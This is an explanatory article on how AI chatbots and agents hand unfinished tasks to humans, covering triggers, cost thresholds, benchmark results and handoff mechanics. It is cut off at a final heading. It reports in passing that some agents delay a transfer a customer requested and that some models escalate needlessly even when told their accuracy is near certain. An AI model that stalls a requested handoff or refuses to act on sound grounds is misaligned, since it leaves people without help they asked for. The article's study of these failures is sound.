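# Escalation from AI agents and chatbots to humans partway through a task

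## What it means for an AI to escalate a task midway

An AI system escalates a task midway when it passes the unfinished task to a person, who becomes responsible for the next step. A shop's chatbot may answer questions about a delivery and then bring in an employee when the parcel turns out to be lost. A language-model agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a code editor. It may fill in most of an online form and then leave its user to log in and pay.

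The handoff is the transfer of the task, including whatever information and control pass with it. The receiver is the person who takes over. The receiver needs to know the task state: what the AI has done, what it has left half done, what it has promised and what remains to be done.

An AI can hand over full control of a conversation while passing on very little of the task state. Under Meta's *Handover Protocol*, a set of rules for business messaging, a bot that cannot understand a customer can pass "thread control" to an inbox where staff reply by hand. The notice of the transfer names the previous and new owners of the conversation and has a single free-text field for anything else. Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference* says the receiving application should start replying once that notice arrives, so responsibility for the next message moves even if the field is empty.

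Commercial service products send more than this. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread for the employee who continues it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reviews these three products and finds evidence that context reaches the employee, but none that the employee has understood it. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposes a fuller package containing the chat log, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task at the moment of failure and an explanation of why the agent stopped. Xu's prototype produced only three handoffs in 517 runs, one of which succeeded, so the design has barely been tested.

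### A double booking, and three things that are not escalation

In an invented case, a customer has booked a hotel room twice. Over 14 messages, the company's chatbot checks the customer's identity, cancels the second booking and promises a refund within five days. It then finds that the $240 refund exceeds the $100 it may pay out, so it passes the chat to an employee.

If the bot had instead stopped earlier to ask which of the two bookings the customer wanted to keep, that would have been a clarifying question, where the customer supplies a fact and the bot carries on. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and agents share, calls this kind of interruption a "whisper". A whisper is a narrow question with a fixed set of possible answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. Because the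 default lets the agent proceed without the person, the agent never hands over the task.

A request for approval comes closer to escalation, but the software keeps the task after a person makes the decision. The bot could have asked an employee to approve the $240 refund and then issued it itself. Shahid and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a software support agent proposes a credit above a policy threshold and asks for human review. A reviewer rewrites the message and changes the amount, which crosses a second threshold and brings in another reviewer. After they approve the credit, a different software agent issues it. The same spending limit can therefore produce an approval request in one company and an escalation in another, depending on who has to act after the decision. Escalation demands much more of the person, because a reviewer has to understand only one proposed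 action, whereas someone who takes over the task has to understand everything that still needs doing and everything already said to the customer. The distinction is less clear when a reviewer redoes most of the draft.

The bot might also have given the customer a phone number and closed the chat. This is a referral, and nobody at the company has taken on the problem. The customer still needs the company to solve it, and will have to explain it again from the start to whoever answers.

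Some authors use "escalation" more broadly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies "agent-to-human escalation" to requests for missing information, approvals, credentials and physical help, as well as to conflicts between policies and judgments for which a person must accept responsibility. In many of these cases, the agent keeps the task. The narrower meaning is more useful for studying takeovers, because only a person who has to continue the task faces the difficulty of picking up someone else's half-finished work.

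By that narrower meaning, most of the pauses in everyday agent use are something else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops working, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
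| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, so the exact shares call for some caution. None of the groups is simply Claude handing the job back, although a user who has to run a test or fetch a password does perform one step of it. Users can also take over on their own initiative. Of the times users interrupted Claude Code, 7% were because they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code.

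### Three settings

In customer service, escalated tasks usually go to an employee. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how this works on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. A chatbot handles after-sales problems first, and if it does not resolve one, the customer can go on to a human agent in the same chat window. The customer sees one continuous conversation, which the employee joins partway through.

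Coding and browser agents normally escalate to the user who set the task. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented a browser agent that asked its user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), and handed back control when it got stuck. OpenAI listed this "takeover mode" separately from confirmations, in which the user only approves an action such as sending an email. A login is a very small escalation because the agent usually resumes a moment later, while stopping a task for good is a larger one. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, that tool pauses when it needs information or confirmation, but stops and returns the page or source to the user when it reaches a step it does not support. At launch, unsupported steps included signing in and paying. The user then moves into a role that the AI Agent Index's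 *ChatGPT Agent* entry calls an "executor", who can take control and do things personally, as opposed to an "operator", who directs the agent.

Users in this position already know what they wanted, whereas a hotel employee has to find out. But users may not know what the agent did. Cloud browser tasks can continue in the background after the user leaves the conversation, so the user may return to a page without having seen how the agent got there.

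In the clinical setting, by contrast, the transfer to a human is planned. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adult patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted by text with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took each patient's history and presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The doctor or nurse practitioner then received the transcript and an automatic summary. Every patient was due to see a clinician anyway, so the handoff did not mean the AI had failed. The handoff itself could still fail, and in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed, they reported having had no chance to review the transcript or the summary before the appointment. Clinicians returned surveys for only about three in five visits, so the share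 across all visits could be higher or lower.

### On-call receivers and supervisors

The human who receives the task may be an on-call receiver, who had no part in it until it arrived, or a supervisor, who was responsible for watching the AI while it worked. Much of the evidence about takeovers depends on which of them takes over, since a supervisor has at least had the opportunity to follow events.

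The AMIE study used different people to watch the chats and to take over the patient's care. Seven board-certified physicians took turns watching the chats live through a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if, for instance, they saw a potential for clinical harm. They never had to stop a chat. The clinician who later saw the patient had not watched the chat and had at most a document to work from.

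Alibaba has used both arrangements on the same platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older process in which a rule-based chatbot sorted incoming problems and unresolved ones went to on-call receivers, who were new to the conversation. In a field experiment in August 2024, the company made 302 workers supervisors of an agent built on a language model. Each of the agent's chats had a designated worker, who "retained responsibility for service completion" and took over when a monitoring algorithm raised an alert or the worker judged it necessary.

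As that phrase shows, passing on responsibility can mean handing over the next step or handing over accountability for the outcome. Alibaba's supervisors were accountable for the outcome of the chat from the beginning, and an escalation also made them responsible for writing the messages and finding the solution. An on-call receiver takes on both responsibilities at once. The next step defines an escalation because it is handed over in both arrangements.

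A person assigned to supervise a chat may not be watching it closely. The workers in the experiment were also resolving other customers' chats by themselves, and Alibaba added the monitoring algorithm because people had a limited capacity to monitor chats. A supervisor who was busy elsewhere may know little more about a chat than a colleague who has never seen it. This affects readiness, a person's ability to take over and act well within the time available.

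An agent's user can be a supervisor or closer to being on call. Operator had a "watch mode" that required close supervision on email and financial sites, which made the user a full supervisor. A user who starts a background task and goes to lunch is more like someone on call, except that the user already knows the goal.

### From phone menus to a transfer tool

Automated phone menus have long let callers press 0 to reach an operator, which for many people is still the most familiar form of escalation. Speech recognition let the system initiate the transfer too. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011; first published in a journal in 2002) studied 4,692 calls to an experimental AT&T system named How May I Help You. The system sorted requests into 14 tasks it could handle and an "other" category that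 went to a human operator. A human agent also monitored every call and could take over on noticing a problem, so a person could enter a call either at the system's request or on their own initiative. Text chat brought the same arrangement to shops and messaging apps, where a bot answers first and staff are available to take over. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) named the problem "machine-human chatting handoff" and trained a model to mark the messages in a sales chat at which a human should step in. With language-model agents, transferring became another tool the agent can call. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of retail and airline service agents, the tool for transferring a customer to a human is listed alongside those for cancelling an order or changing a flight, and the agent is instructed to use it only for requests outside the scope of its actions.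 The test simulates a customer but no employee, and it scores the final state of the company's database and what the agent told the customer, not how well a human could have handled the transferred chat.

### What the hotel employee has to know

The employee who receives the invented hotel case is an on-call receiver and faces a customer who has already exchanged 14 messages with the company. To continue without repeating work or contradicting the bot, the employee must know that:

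- the customer booked the room twice by mistake and wants the money back for one booking;
- the bot has already checked the customer's identity;
- the bot has cancelled the second booking, and the first still stands;
- the company owes a refund of $240 and has not issued it;
- the bot promised the customer that refund within five days;
- the bot stopped because the amount exceeds its $100 limit, and for no other reason;
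- somebody with the authority must now issue the refund and tell the customer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an escalating agent hand over at least five things: the original goal word for word, a summary of progress that includes failed attempts, the reason for escalating, the saved state from which the agent could resume, and suggested next steps clearly labeled as suggestions. This list fits the hotel case fairly well, with two exceptions. The saved state helps an agent that will get the task back, but here the employee will finish it. The list also has no separate entry for promises. An employee who sees a cancelled booking and an unpaid refund, but not the bot's five-day promise, could process the refund on the company's ordinary schedule and unknowingly break that promise.

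The handoff begins with a trigger, the event, rule or estimate that causes the escalation. In the hotel case, the trigger was the $100 limit, and it came at a bad time because the bot had already made the promise. The route is how the chat reaches a particular employee, perhaps after a wait. A handoff summary, a short account of the task state written for the receiver, may come with the chat. The employee then reads, checks and pieces together what happened. The time and effort this takes before any useful work is the reconstruction cost. The employee can then take the first real step, which is to issue the $240 or explain to the customer why it will be late.

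## How the system decides to hand over

Five triggers for a handover are common: a fixed rule, such as a hotel bot's refund limit; a customer's request for a person; repeated failure; a trained classifier's prediction of failure; and the agent's decision to call a transfer tool. One service can use several of them.

### Requests and fixed rules

The simplest trigger is a customer asking for a person, which the laws of some countries entitle them to do. The system checks the latest message or detects a button press, then outputs yes or no. This process fails when the bot recognizes the request but delays the transfer. *XYEval* (2026) reproduces such a chat from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench that adds technical support for mobile phones. A simulated customer who cannot send picture messages says that a human agent would fix the problem. The AI agent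 first has the customer reset a network setting, change the Wi-Fi calling setting and change app permissions. It transfers the chat only after a second, angrier demand. The delay was not clearly wrong, since any of those steps might have worked, but a real employee would then have to deal with an annoyed customer and a phone with several changed settings.

Some customers don't want to be transferred to a human. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, includes simulated callers who must refuse a transfer when the agent proposes one, so the agent has to find another way to help.

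A fixed rule checks one particular fact, such as an amount or a keyword, and always gives the same output for it. For example, τ-bench's airline policy requires an agent to transfer a customer who wants to cancel a trip after flying part of it. A rule that checks a database field will usually get the fact right, but it can still trigger a handover at a bad moment, as the hotel bot's limit did.

Rules that search ordinary language for particular words are much less dependable. A rule that looks for "lawyer" or "sue" will miss a customer who writes "see you in court". In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested rules that searched healthcare messages for contradictions, missing information and warning signs. The rules caught all 30 test phrases that used the expected wording and none of the 30 paraphrases written to avoid it. Performance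 on real messages would probably fall somewhere in between. The rules also raised false alarms. For example, one that looked for a numb arm matched "pharmacy, lot number", which contains the letters "arm" and "numb".

### Noticing that the AI is stuck

Other triggers depend on the agent's recent actions and how long it has taken. In Xu's *Agentic Metacognition* design, a second program monitors the agent and hands the task to a person if the agent repeats a tool call with the same inputs, say three times. The monitor also reacts to unusually long delays and tasks that look too complex or risky for the agent.

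Repetition is easy to detect, but the agent has already failed more than once by the time the system detects it. A strict limit on repeated attempts will also interrupt an agent whose next attempt would have worked because a busy server had recovered. An agent that rewords its failing request each time may never reach the limit.

Xu's prototype raised the success rate from 75.8% of 512 runs to 83.6% of 517. That is about 40 more successes than the original rate would have produced, and the monitor's three handoffs are far too few to explain the improvement. The runs averaged 10 microseconds without the monitor and 123 with it, far less time than a single call to a language model takes, so they were presumably simulations. They covered one predefined type of failure and provide almost no evidence on whether such a monitor would help real people take over from real agents.

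### Predicting failure from the conversation

A classifier can look for subtler signs of trouble. Walker and colleagues trained one for AT&T's phone system nearly two decades before Liu and colleagues' 2020 work on machine-human chatting handoff, which set the pattern for text chat. In text chat, the classifier labels each message "normal" or "transferable", meaning that a person should take over at that point.

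Five experts labeled 7,500 Chinese customer-service chats from Taobao, 3,500 about clothing and 4,000 about makeup. They marked a message as transferable if the customer asked for a person, expressed negative emotion or received an unsatisfactory answer. They could also mark one when the customer or the bot repeated itself. About 19% of messages were marked, and 93% of chats contained at least one. Few of the chats therefore went well throughout, so the data are a poor basis for estimating how often a classifier would interrupt such chats needlessly.

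The researchers' model, DAMI, represents each message by its words, their order and grammatical roles, and a score for emotional tone. It gives extra weight to rare words, on the theory that they make a message harder to understand. It then compares the message with every earlier one, because a customer who asks the same thing twice probably did not get a useful answer. A network that processes the messages in order then outputs the probability that the chat should be transferred to a human at that message.

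The main results use F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged messages that should have been flagged) with recall (the share of messages that should have been flagged that the model did flag). DAMI scored 67% on the clothing chats and 69% on the makeup chats, while the best competing model scored 62% on both. Removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered DAMI's scores by 3.5 and 5.5 points. Removing emotional tone lowered them by only 1.1 and 3.6 points, so repetition seems to have been the more useful signal.

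F1 is harsh on near misses. If a model transfers a chat one message too early, F1 counts both a false alarm and a missed handoff, although the employee has lost very little time and the customer may be better off. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a second score, Golden Transfer within Tolerance. It rates each predicted transfer by its distance *d*, in messages, from the nearest correct one:

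score = exp(−*d*² / 2*T*²)

The researchers set the tolerance, *T*, to 1, 2 or 3. A transfer one message early then scores 0.61, 0.88 or 0.95 respectively, where F1 would give it zero. Another setting can penalize late transfers more than early ones if customers' patience matters most, or early transfers more if employees' time is scarcer. The published results penalize early and late transfers equally.

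This score also has a gap, because it averages only over the transfers that the model predicts. A model that misses the first two justified handoffs in a chat and catches the third gets full marks, though in live service that customer would have waited much longer for help. DAMI sometimes flagged trouble early. In one chat about a promotion, it flagged the seventh message, a long and unhelpful reply from the bot, five messages before the customer asked whether any human was there.

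Later researchers added customer satisfaction and labor cost. In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained one model to predict both the handoff points and the customer's final rating. They found that chats with later handoff points tended to have lower ratings. This does not show that delay caused the dissatisfaction. Annotators marked unhappy messages as transferable, so a chat that ended badly was likely to have a late handoff point anyway.

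*Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (Zhong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) added a penalty for the labor each transfer would use. Needless transfers fell from 59.0% to 53.4% of the model's errors on the clothing chats and from 56.6% to 54.2% on the makeup chats, while F1 barely changed. Because these are shares of all errors, some of the decline could be due to an increase in missed handoffs.

These models all learn from annotators' judgments of when a person should step in, not from data on whether a person would have done better than the bot.

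### Leaving the decision to the agent

A language-model agent can make the decision itself. It reads the whole conversation, its instructions and the results of its earlier actions, and calls a transfer tool to hand over. This lets it recognize situations that no written rule covers. It can also hand over a problem it could have solved, or keep working on one it can't solve.

The transfer rule in Yao and colleagues' τ-bench depends only on whether a request is outside the agent's scope. This is not quite the right test, because a human may also be unable to fulfill the request. Under the airline policy, for example, even a human agent cannot change the number of passengers on a booking, so a transfer would only make the customer wait longer for the same refusal.

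The agent can also give a reason for stopping. Under the draft standard by Shahid and colleagues, an agent that declines to continue chooses a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. This helps the receiver get started, because a limit on authority may require only a signature, while insufficient evidence means somebody has to investigate.

### When a handoff is worth its cost

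A company has to compare the cost of letting the AI continue with the cost of bringing in a person, whichever trigger it uses. Let *p* be the chance that the AI completes the task and *q* the chance that the person does. Let *L* be the loss if the task fails, and *C* the full cost of a handoff, including the employee's time, the customer's wait and the reconstruction cost.

If the AI continues, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If a person takes over, the company pays *C* for certain and still risks failure, for a total of *C* + (1 − *q*)*L*. A handoff is the cheaper option when

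*C* + (1 − *q*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*,

which simplifies to

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *C*.

The AI should escalate when the person's better chance of success is worth more than the cost of the handoff. Dividing by *L* gives the threshold *q* − *C*/*L*, and the AI should escalate when its own chance of success, *p*, is below it.

Suppose an employee succeeds 95% of the time, a failure costs $60 and a handoff costs $12. The threshold is 0.95 − 12/60, or 75%. If a better handoff summary saves the employee reading time and cuts the handoff cost to $9, the threshold rises to 80%. A task that the AI has a 78% chance of completing should stay with the AI in the first case and go to the employee in the second. Better summaries can therefore justify more escalations, but a company that judges its chatbot by how few chats reach a person would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had got worse.

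*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a person who is always right. Setting *q* to 1 would raise the threshold in the example from 0.75 to 0.80, and the company would lose money on every task it escalated between those two values. The difference is larger when the person is more fallible. When the person has no better chance of being right than the AI, as with the passenger numbers, no handoff is worth paying for.

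### Why the AI's chance of success is hard to estimate

A company can estimate *C* and *L* from wages and past complaints, but *p* is harder to estimate. The obvious method, asking the model how confident it is, works poorly. In the healthcare study by Zheng and colleagues, five small open-weight models gave average confidence ratings of 83% to 95%, and the ratings hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. When a right decision was paired with a wrong one, the model had given the wrong one a lower rating between 48% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule tuned to escalate on low confidence alone changed none of the models' decisions.

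*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a model's confidence at each step of a task should track the chance that the whole task will eventually succeed, because many different next steps may be reasonable. Such forecasts are tricky to test. A score that just falls as tasks get longer or harder will look accurate across a mixed set of tasks, even if it doesn't show which of two similar attempts is going wrong.

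Training data are also hard to collect. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that every example requires a complete run of the agent and a judgment of whether it succeeded. In live service, once a person takes over a chat, the company never learns whether the AI would have finished it. Its records therefore show results mainly for the chats the AI kept, which are probably the easier ones. To find out about the others, the company would have to let the AI continue with some chats that it would normally escalate.

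### How well agents judge when to stop

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the escalation decision by itself by supplying *p*. Eight language models made predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. They also received a note with the accuracy of a simple statistical model in similar cases. The accuracy at which the models escalated half the time ranged from 53% to above 100%, so some tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones in the same family.

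DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then set the cost of an error at four times the cost of escalating, which made the correct threshold 75%. GPT-5-mini made the correct choice 65% of the time at first, and 87% when it was told the costs and allowed to reason more. Fine-tuning a small model to write out the calculation raised its score to 100%, but the score fell to about 84% without the note on accuracy. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic of the cost rule, so estimating *p* is the harder part.

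Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could recognize from the case itself that a person was needed. They wrote 400 synthetic healthcare episodes in which information might be missing, outdated or contradictory, or a warning sign might appear late. The models could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Even when the prompt told them to look for these problems, they missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. One model answered 91% of the cases it should have escalated, and another asked a clarifying question in 70% of its own. Adding the pattern-matching rules cut the misses to between 12% and 24% but caused more needless escalations. One researcher, rather than a panel of clinicians, decided the correct answers. The largest model had only 9.7 billion parameters, so the miss rates apply to small models, and leading ones could do much better.

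Leading models have also had trouble knowing when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 coding and database tasks and added three to five gaps to each, such as leaving "quick" undefined in a request to count "quick pit stops". An agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about those gaps. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

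| Model | Database tasks solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Coding tasks solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

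These were clarifying questions, not handoffs, but both require an agent to recognize a gap it cannot fill itself. The test is also severe, because an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap. All four models now have successors. Trinh and colleagues also showed that the skill can be trained. When they rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks.

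Bringing people in too readily also causes problems. Only 26% to 57% of the questions asked in HiL-Bench were relevant to a gap. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, examined 13 tasks that human intervention had spoiled. A language model judged that seven of the interventions came too early and that the other six were redundant or distracting.

There is less evidence about transfers themselves. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to the company's database, so an agent may pass them without acting. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that transferred every customer immediately would also leave the database unchanged, so it should pass the same tasks without judging when a person is necessary.

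In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues report results separately for phone-support tasks that only a transfer can resolve. Across all phone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of first attempts and three other models on around half, but most of those tasks test troubleshooting. The simulated customers made errors in 16% of the phone-support chats that annotators reviewed, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline service. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) examined 11 failures by GPT-5-mini on τ²-bench and found only one transfer that came too early, but 11 cases are too few to establish how common the mistake is.

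A better test would check separately whether a transfer was justified and whether it happened. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for customer-service chats, and it does not count giving out a phone number as an escalation. Some narrow systems appear to do well by such measures. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handoffs by an agent that sorts customers' problems in a regulated industry. However, the human's takeover can still go badly after a well-timed transfer, and these tests generally stop at the transfer. In EVA-Bench, for example, the simulated caller ends the call as soon as the transfer begins.

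### What changes when the handoff comes late

If the hotel bot had compared the $240 refund with its $100 limit right after checking the customer's identity, the employee would have received a simple request with both bookings still in place. Once the bot cancels the second booking, the employee also has to find out what it cancelled and whether the refund has gone out. Once the bot promises the money within five days, the employee has a deadline to meet as well. Each step gives the employee more to check and fewer ways to solve the problem.

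The cost rule can hide this damage if a company applies it to each moment separately. Suppose waiting raises the cost of the handoff from $12 to $18, because there is more to untangle, and lowers the employee's chance of success from 95% to 90%. The threshold then falls from 0.75 to 0.60, so the rule favors letting the bot continue with worse odds than before, because the bot has made the task harder to take over.

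A company should therefore compare the expected cost of handing over now with that of letting the bot try first. In the original example, an immediate handoff has an expected cost of $15, made up of $12 for the handoff and $3 for the risk that the person fails. For a late handoff, these rise to $18 and $6, for a total of $24. If the bot reliably notices its failures and hands them over, trying first is worthwhile whenever the bot's chance of success exceeds 1 − 15/24, or about 38%. If nobody notices a failure until it has cost the full $60, the bot needs a 75% chance. Trying first is a reasonable policy only when failures are easy to spot and cheap to fix.

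Experiments with handoffs between AI models suggest that the effect of handing over late depends on the kind of work. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compared early, middle and late handoffs from a cheap model to a more expensive one. On coding tasks, the final score was 96 after an early handoff and 94 after a late one, and the late handoff cost less than half as much overall. On tasks that turned data into text, the score fell from 49.3 after an early handoff to 45.6 after a late one. Late handoffs mostly preserved quality unless the first model had already produced part of the final output. Delay may cause more problems when the handoff is to a person, who reads more slowly than a model and may also face an angry customer. At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues found that escalations prompted by signs of customer frustration went worse than those that workers started earlier on their own initiative.

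Some late handoffs are unavoidable. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. Most problems became visible only after work had begun. An agent can still make a late handoff easier by checking its limits before it acts and by putting off promises and irreversible steps until it knows it can finish the job.

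## How the task reaches a person

When the hotel bot reaches its $100 limit, it has cancelled the second booking but has not issued the $240 refund. The company's software now has to stop the bot, save its work, find an employee and give that employee control. Any of these steps can fail, even when the decision to escalate was right.

### Stopping with the work half done

The handoff would be harder if the bot had been allowed to issue refunds. It might have sent the payment request and then lost its connection before getting a reply. If the log contained only "refund requested", the employee would have to check whether the payment went through before doing anything else. Otherwise, the customer might be paid twice or not at all.

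Programmers usually guard against double payments with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. According to the payment company Stripe's documentation, if a second request arrives with the same key, Stripe returns the result of the first and does not pay again. This protects a program that retries its own request, but it may not protect a handoff, because an employee who opens the payment screen an hour later and types in $240 will normally create a new request with a new key. The hotel can prevent a second refund by building the key from details of the task, such as the booking number plus "duplicate refund", so that the bot and the employee both use the same key.

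The employee often can't undo the bot's work. A single database can reverse a group of changes if one of them fails, but the booking, the payment and the promise to the customer are in different places. The employee can only make up for the old action with a new one, such as rebooking a cancelled room, which another guest may have taken by then.

The bot and the employee might also act at the same time. Suppose the employee starts the refund just as the customer writes, "Actually, can I keep both rooms?" If the bot is still running, it may restore the booking, and the customer ends up with the room and the refund. To prevent this, the system needs to give the task one owner at a time and check who that is before each action.

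Meta's Handover Protocol does this for messages. The application that owns the conversation replies to the customer, while others can receive copies on a "standby" channel. The business can also designate a primary application that can take control back. But the protocol only controls who writes to the customer. The hotel needs a similar check in its booking and payment systems, including for requests the bot sent just before it lost control. One method is to raise a counter each time the owner changes and have those systems refuse any request with an old number.

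### Pausing an agent and starting it again

LangGraph, an agent-building framework from the company LangChain, can save an agent's state as it works. According to LangChain's documentation on interrupts, a developer can make the agent pause for a person's input and wait indefinitely. When the input arrives, LangGraph loads the saved state and continues.

When the agent resumes, it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If that step cancelled a booking before the pause, the agent will send the cancellation again. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

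Pausing this way works well for approvals, where the agent will continue the task afterwards. If an employee finishes the task instead, the hotel should close the saved run once the employee takes over. Otherwise, someone could later restart the agent from a point where the refund was still unpaid, and the agent could pay it again.

Browser agents hand over control more casually. OpenAI's Operator, which the company later folded into ChatGPT, let the user take over the browser to log in and then continued the task. OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered while in control. This protected passwords, but when the user handed the task back, the agent had not seen what the user had changed on the page. A user who logged in and also changed the dates of a trip would have to tell the agent or hope that it noticed.

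ChatGPT's cloud browser avoids this problem by leaving the rest of the task to the user when it reaches a step it doesn't support. This is safer but less convenient.

### Finding the right employee

The hotel refund request has to reach someone who can approve $240. If the system picks the first available employee and that person also has a $100 limit, the customer will have to be transferred again. Skill-based routing is meant to prevent this by matching each case to employees with the right language, training or authority. The system can use the agent's stated reason for stopping to make the match.

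Dividing employees into specialist groups tends to make customers wait longer. A standard queueing model shows why. If λ is the number of chats that arrive per hour and μ is the number one employee can finish per hour, the average wait for that employee is

wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ).

Suppose a chat takes ten minutes on average, so μ is 6, and 4.8 chats arrive per hour. The employee is busy 80% of the time, and customers wait 40 minutes on average. If two specialists each had a separate queue like this, their customers would also wait 40 minutes on average. If both could handle every case and shared one queue, the average wait would fall to about 18 minutes, because neither would sit idle while customers waited for the other.

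In the same model, a poor handoff can also delay people who are not part of it. If the two employees serving the shared queue each need one extra minute per chat to work out what the bot did, the average wait rises from 18 minutes to about 38. The model assumes that chats arrive at random, that they vary widely in length and that no customer gives up. Real queues are often shorter because some customers leave without being helped.

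A company can also offer to call back, so that the customer does not have to stay on the line and the company can move some of the work to a quieter hour. The employee can read the chat before calling, whereas in a live transfer the customer waits while the employee reads. But the customer may miss the call, and the problem may get worse in the meantime. In the hotel example, a callback the next day would also use up one of the five days in which the bot promised the refund.

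Many customers say they would accept some delay to reach a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on customer-service chatbots, cites a company's survey of 594 consumers. In it, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that group, only 12% were willing to wait more than five minutes and another 16% at least 11 minutes. Survey answers are also a weak guide to what people do when they are actually waiting.

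### The chatbot as gatekeeper

A chatbot that solves some requests and passes on the rest is a gatekeeper, like a receptionist or a triage nurse. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) studied why customers avoid such chatbots when they can go straight to a person.

The research began with a survey of 400 people about a recent experience with customer service. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while people resolved 79% to 87%. Respondents rated chatbots 2.2 out of 5 on average and people 3.1. The figures show the basic choice between a shorter wait and a better chance of a solution, though they rely on memory and newer chatbots may resolve more requests.

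A customer who cares only about time should compare the expected length of the two routes. Let *b* be the time spent with the chatbot, *p* the chance that it solves the problem, *w* the wait for a person after it fails and *s* the time that person needs. The chatbot route takes, on average,

*b* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *s*).

If every stage lasts 20 seconds, going directly to a person takes 40 seconds, 20 in line and 20 in service. The chatbot route takes 20 + (1 − *p*) × 40 seconds on average, where *p* is the chatbot's success rate. That is 30 seconds if the chatbot succeeds 75% of the time, 50 seconds if it succeeds 25% of the time, and 40 seconds, the same as going directly to a person, if it succeeds half the time.

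The researchers gave participants 33 such choices, varying the chatbot's success rate, its speed and the wait after it failed. Each participant had to sit through three of their chosen routes before being paid, so a bad choice made them wait longer. Half of the conditions used stages averaging 20 seconds, and the other half used times twice as long. In the first experiment, 597 people passed all the checks.

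Participants used the chatbot more when it was faster or more reliable, but still less than they would have if they had wanted only to save time. To find out why, Kagan and colleagues removed possible reasons one at a time. In one version, the routes had no labels, so participants did not know that one represented a chatbot. They still avoided the route with a possible transfer. In another version, that route always had two service stages and took a fixed amount of time. Participants still avoided it, but less. This suggests that they disliked both not knowing how long the process would take and being passed along at all. The researchers call this combination "gatekeeper aversion".

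Dislike of machines played a smaller role. When the chatbot and the person offered the same process and success rate, 51 of 100 participants chose the chatbot. The chatbot label reduced use of the two-stage route only when the waits were longer. Dislike of the chatbot had a somewhat larger effect in a later experiment where research assistants answered in a live chat, so experiments that use only on-screen labels may underestimate it.

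Participants were more willing to use the chatbot when they were told the average total time for each route. When waits were short, they were also more willing to use it if it admitted that it could not solve a problem, rather than always offering an answer that might be wrong. The researchers also suggest moving customers up the queue after a chatbot fails to solve their problem. Using their model, they estimate that changes of this kind could save a moderately busy service up to 19.7% of its staffing costs.

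Those savings come from a model. In the experiments, waits lasted seconds, the second stage always worked, and participants had no real problem to explain again. If customers expect to repeat themselves after a transfer, their reluctance to start with a chatbot may be stronger outside the laboratory, and more reasonable.

### When the person is somewhere else

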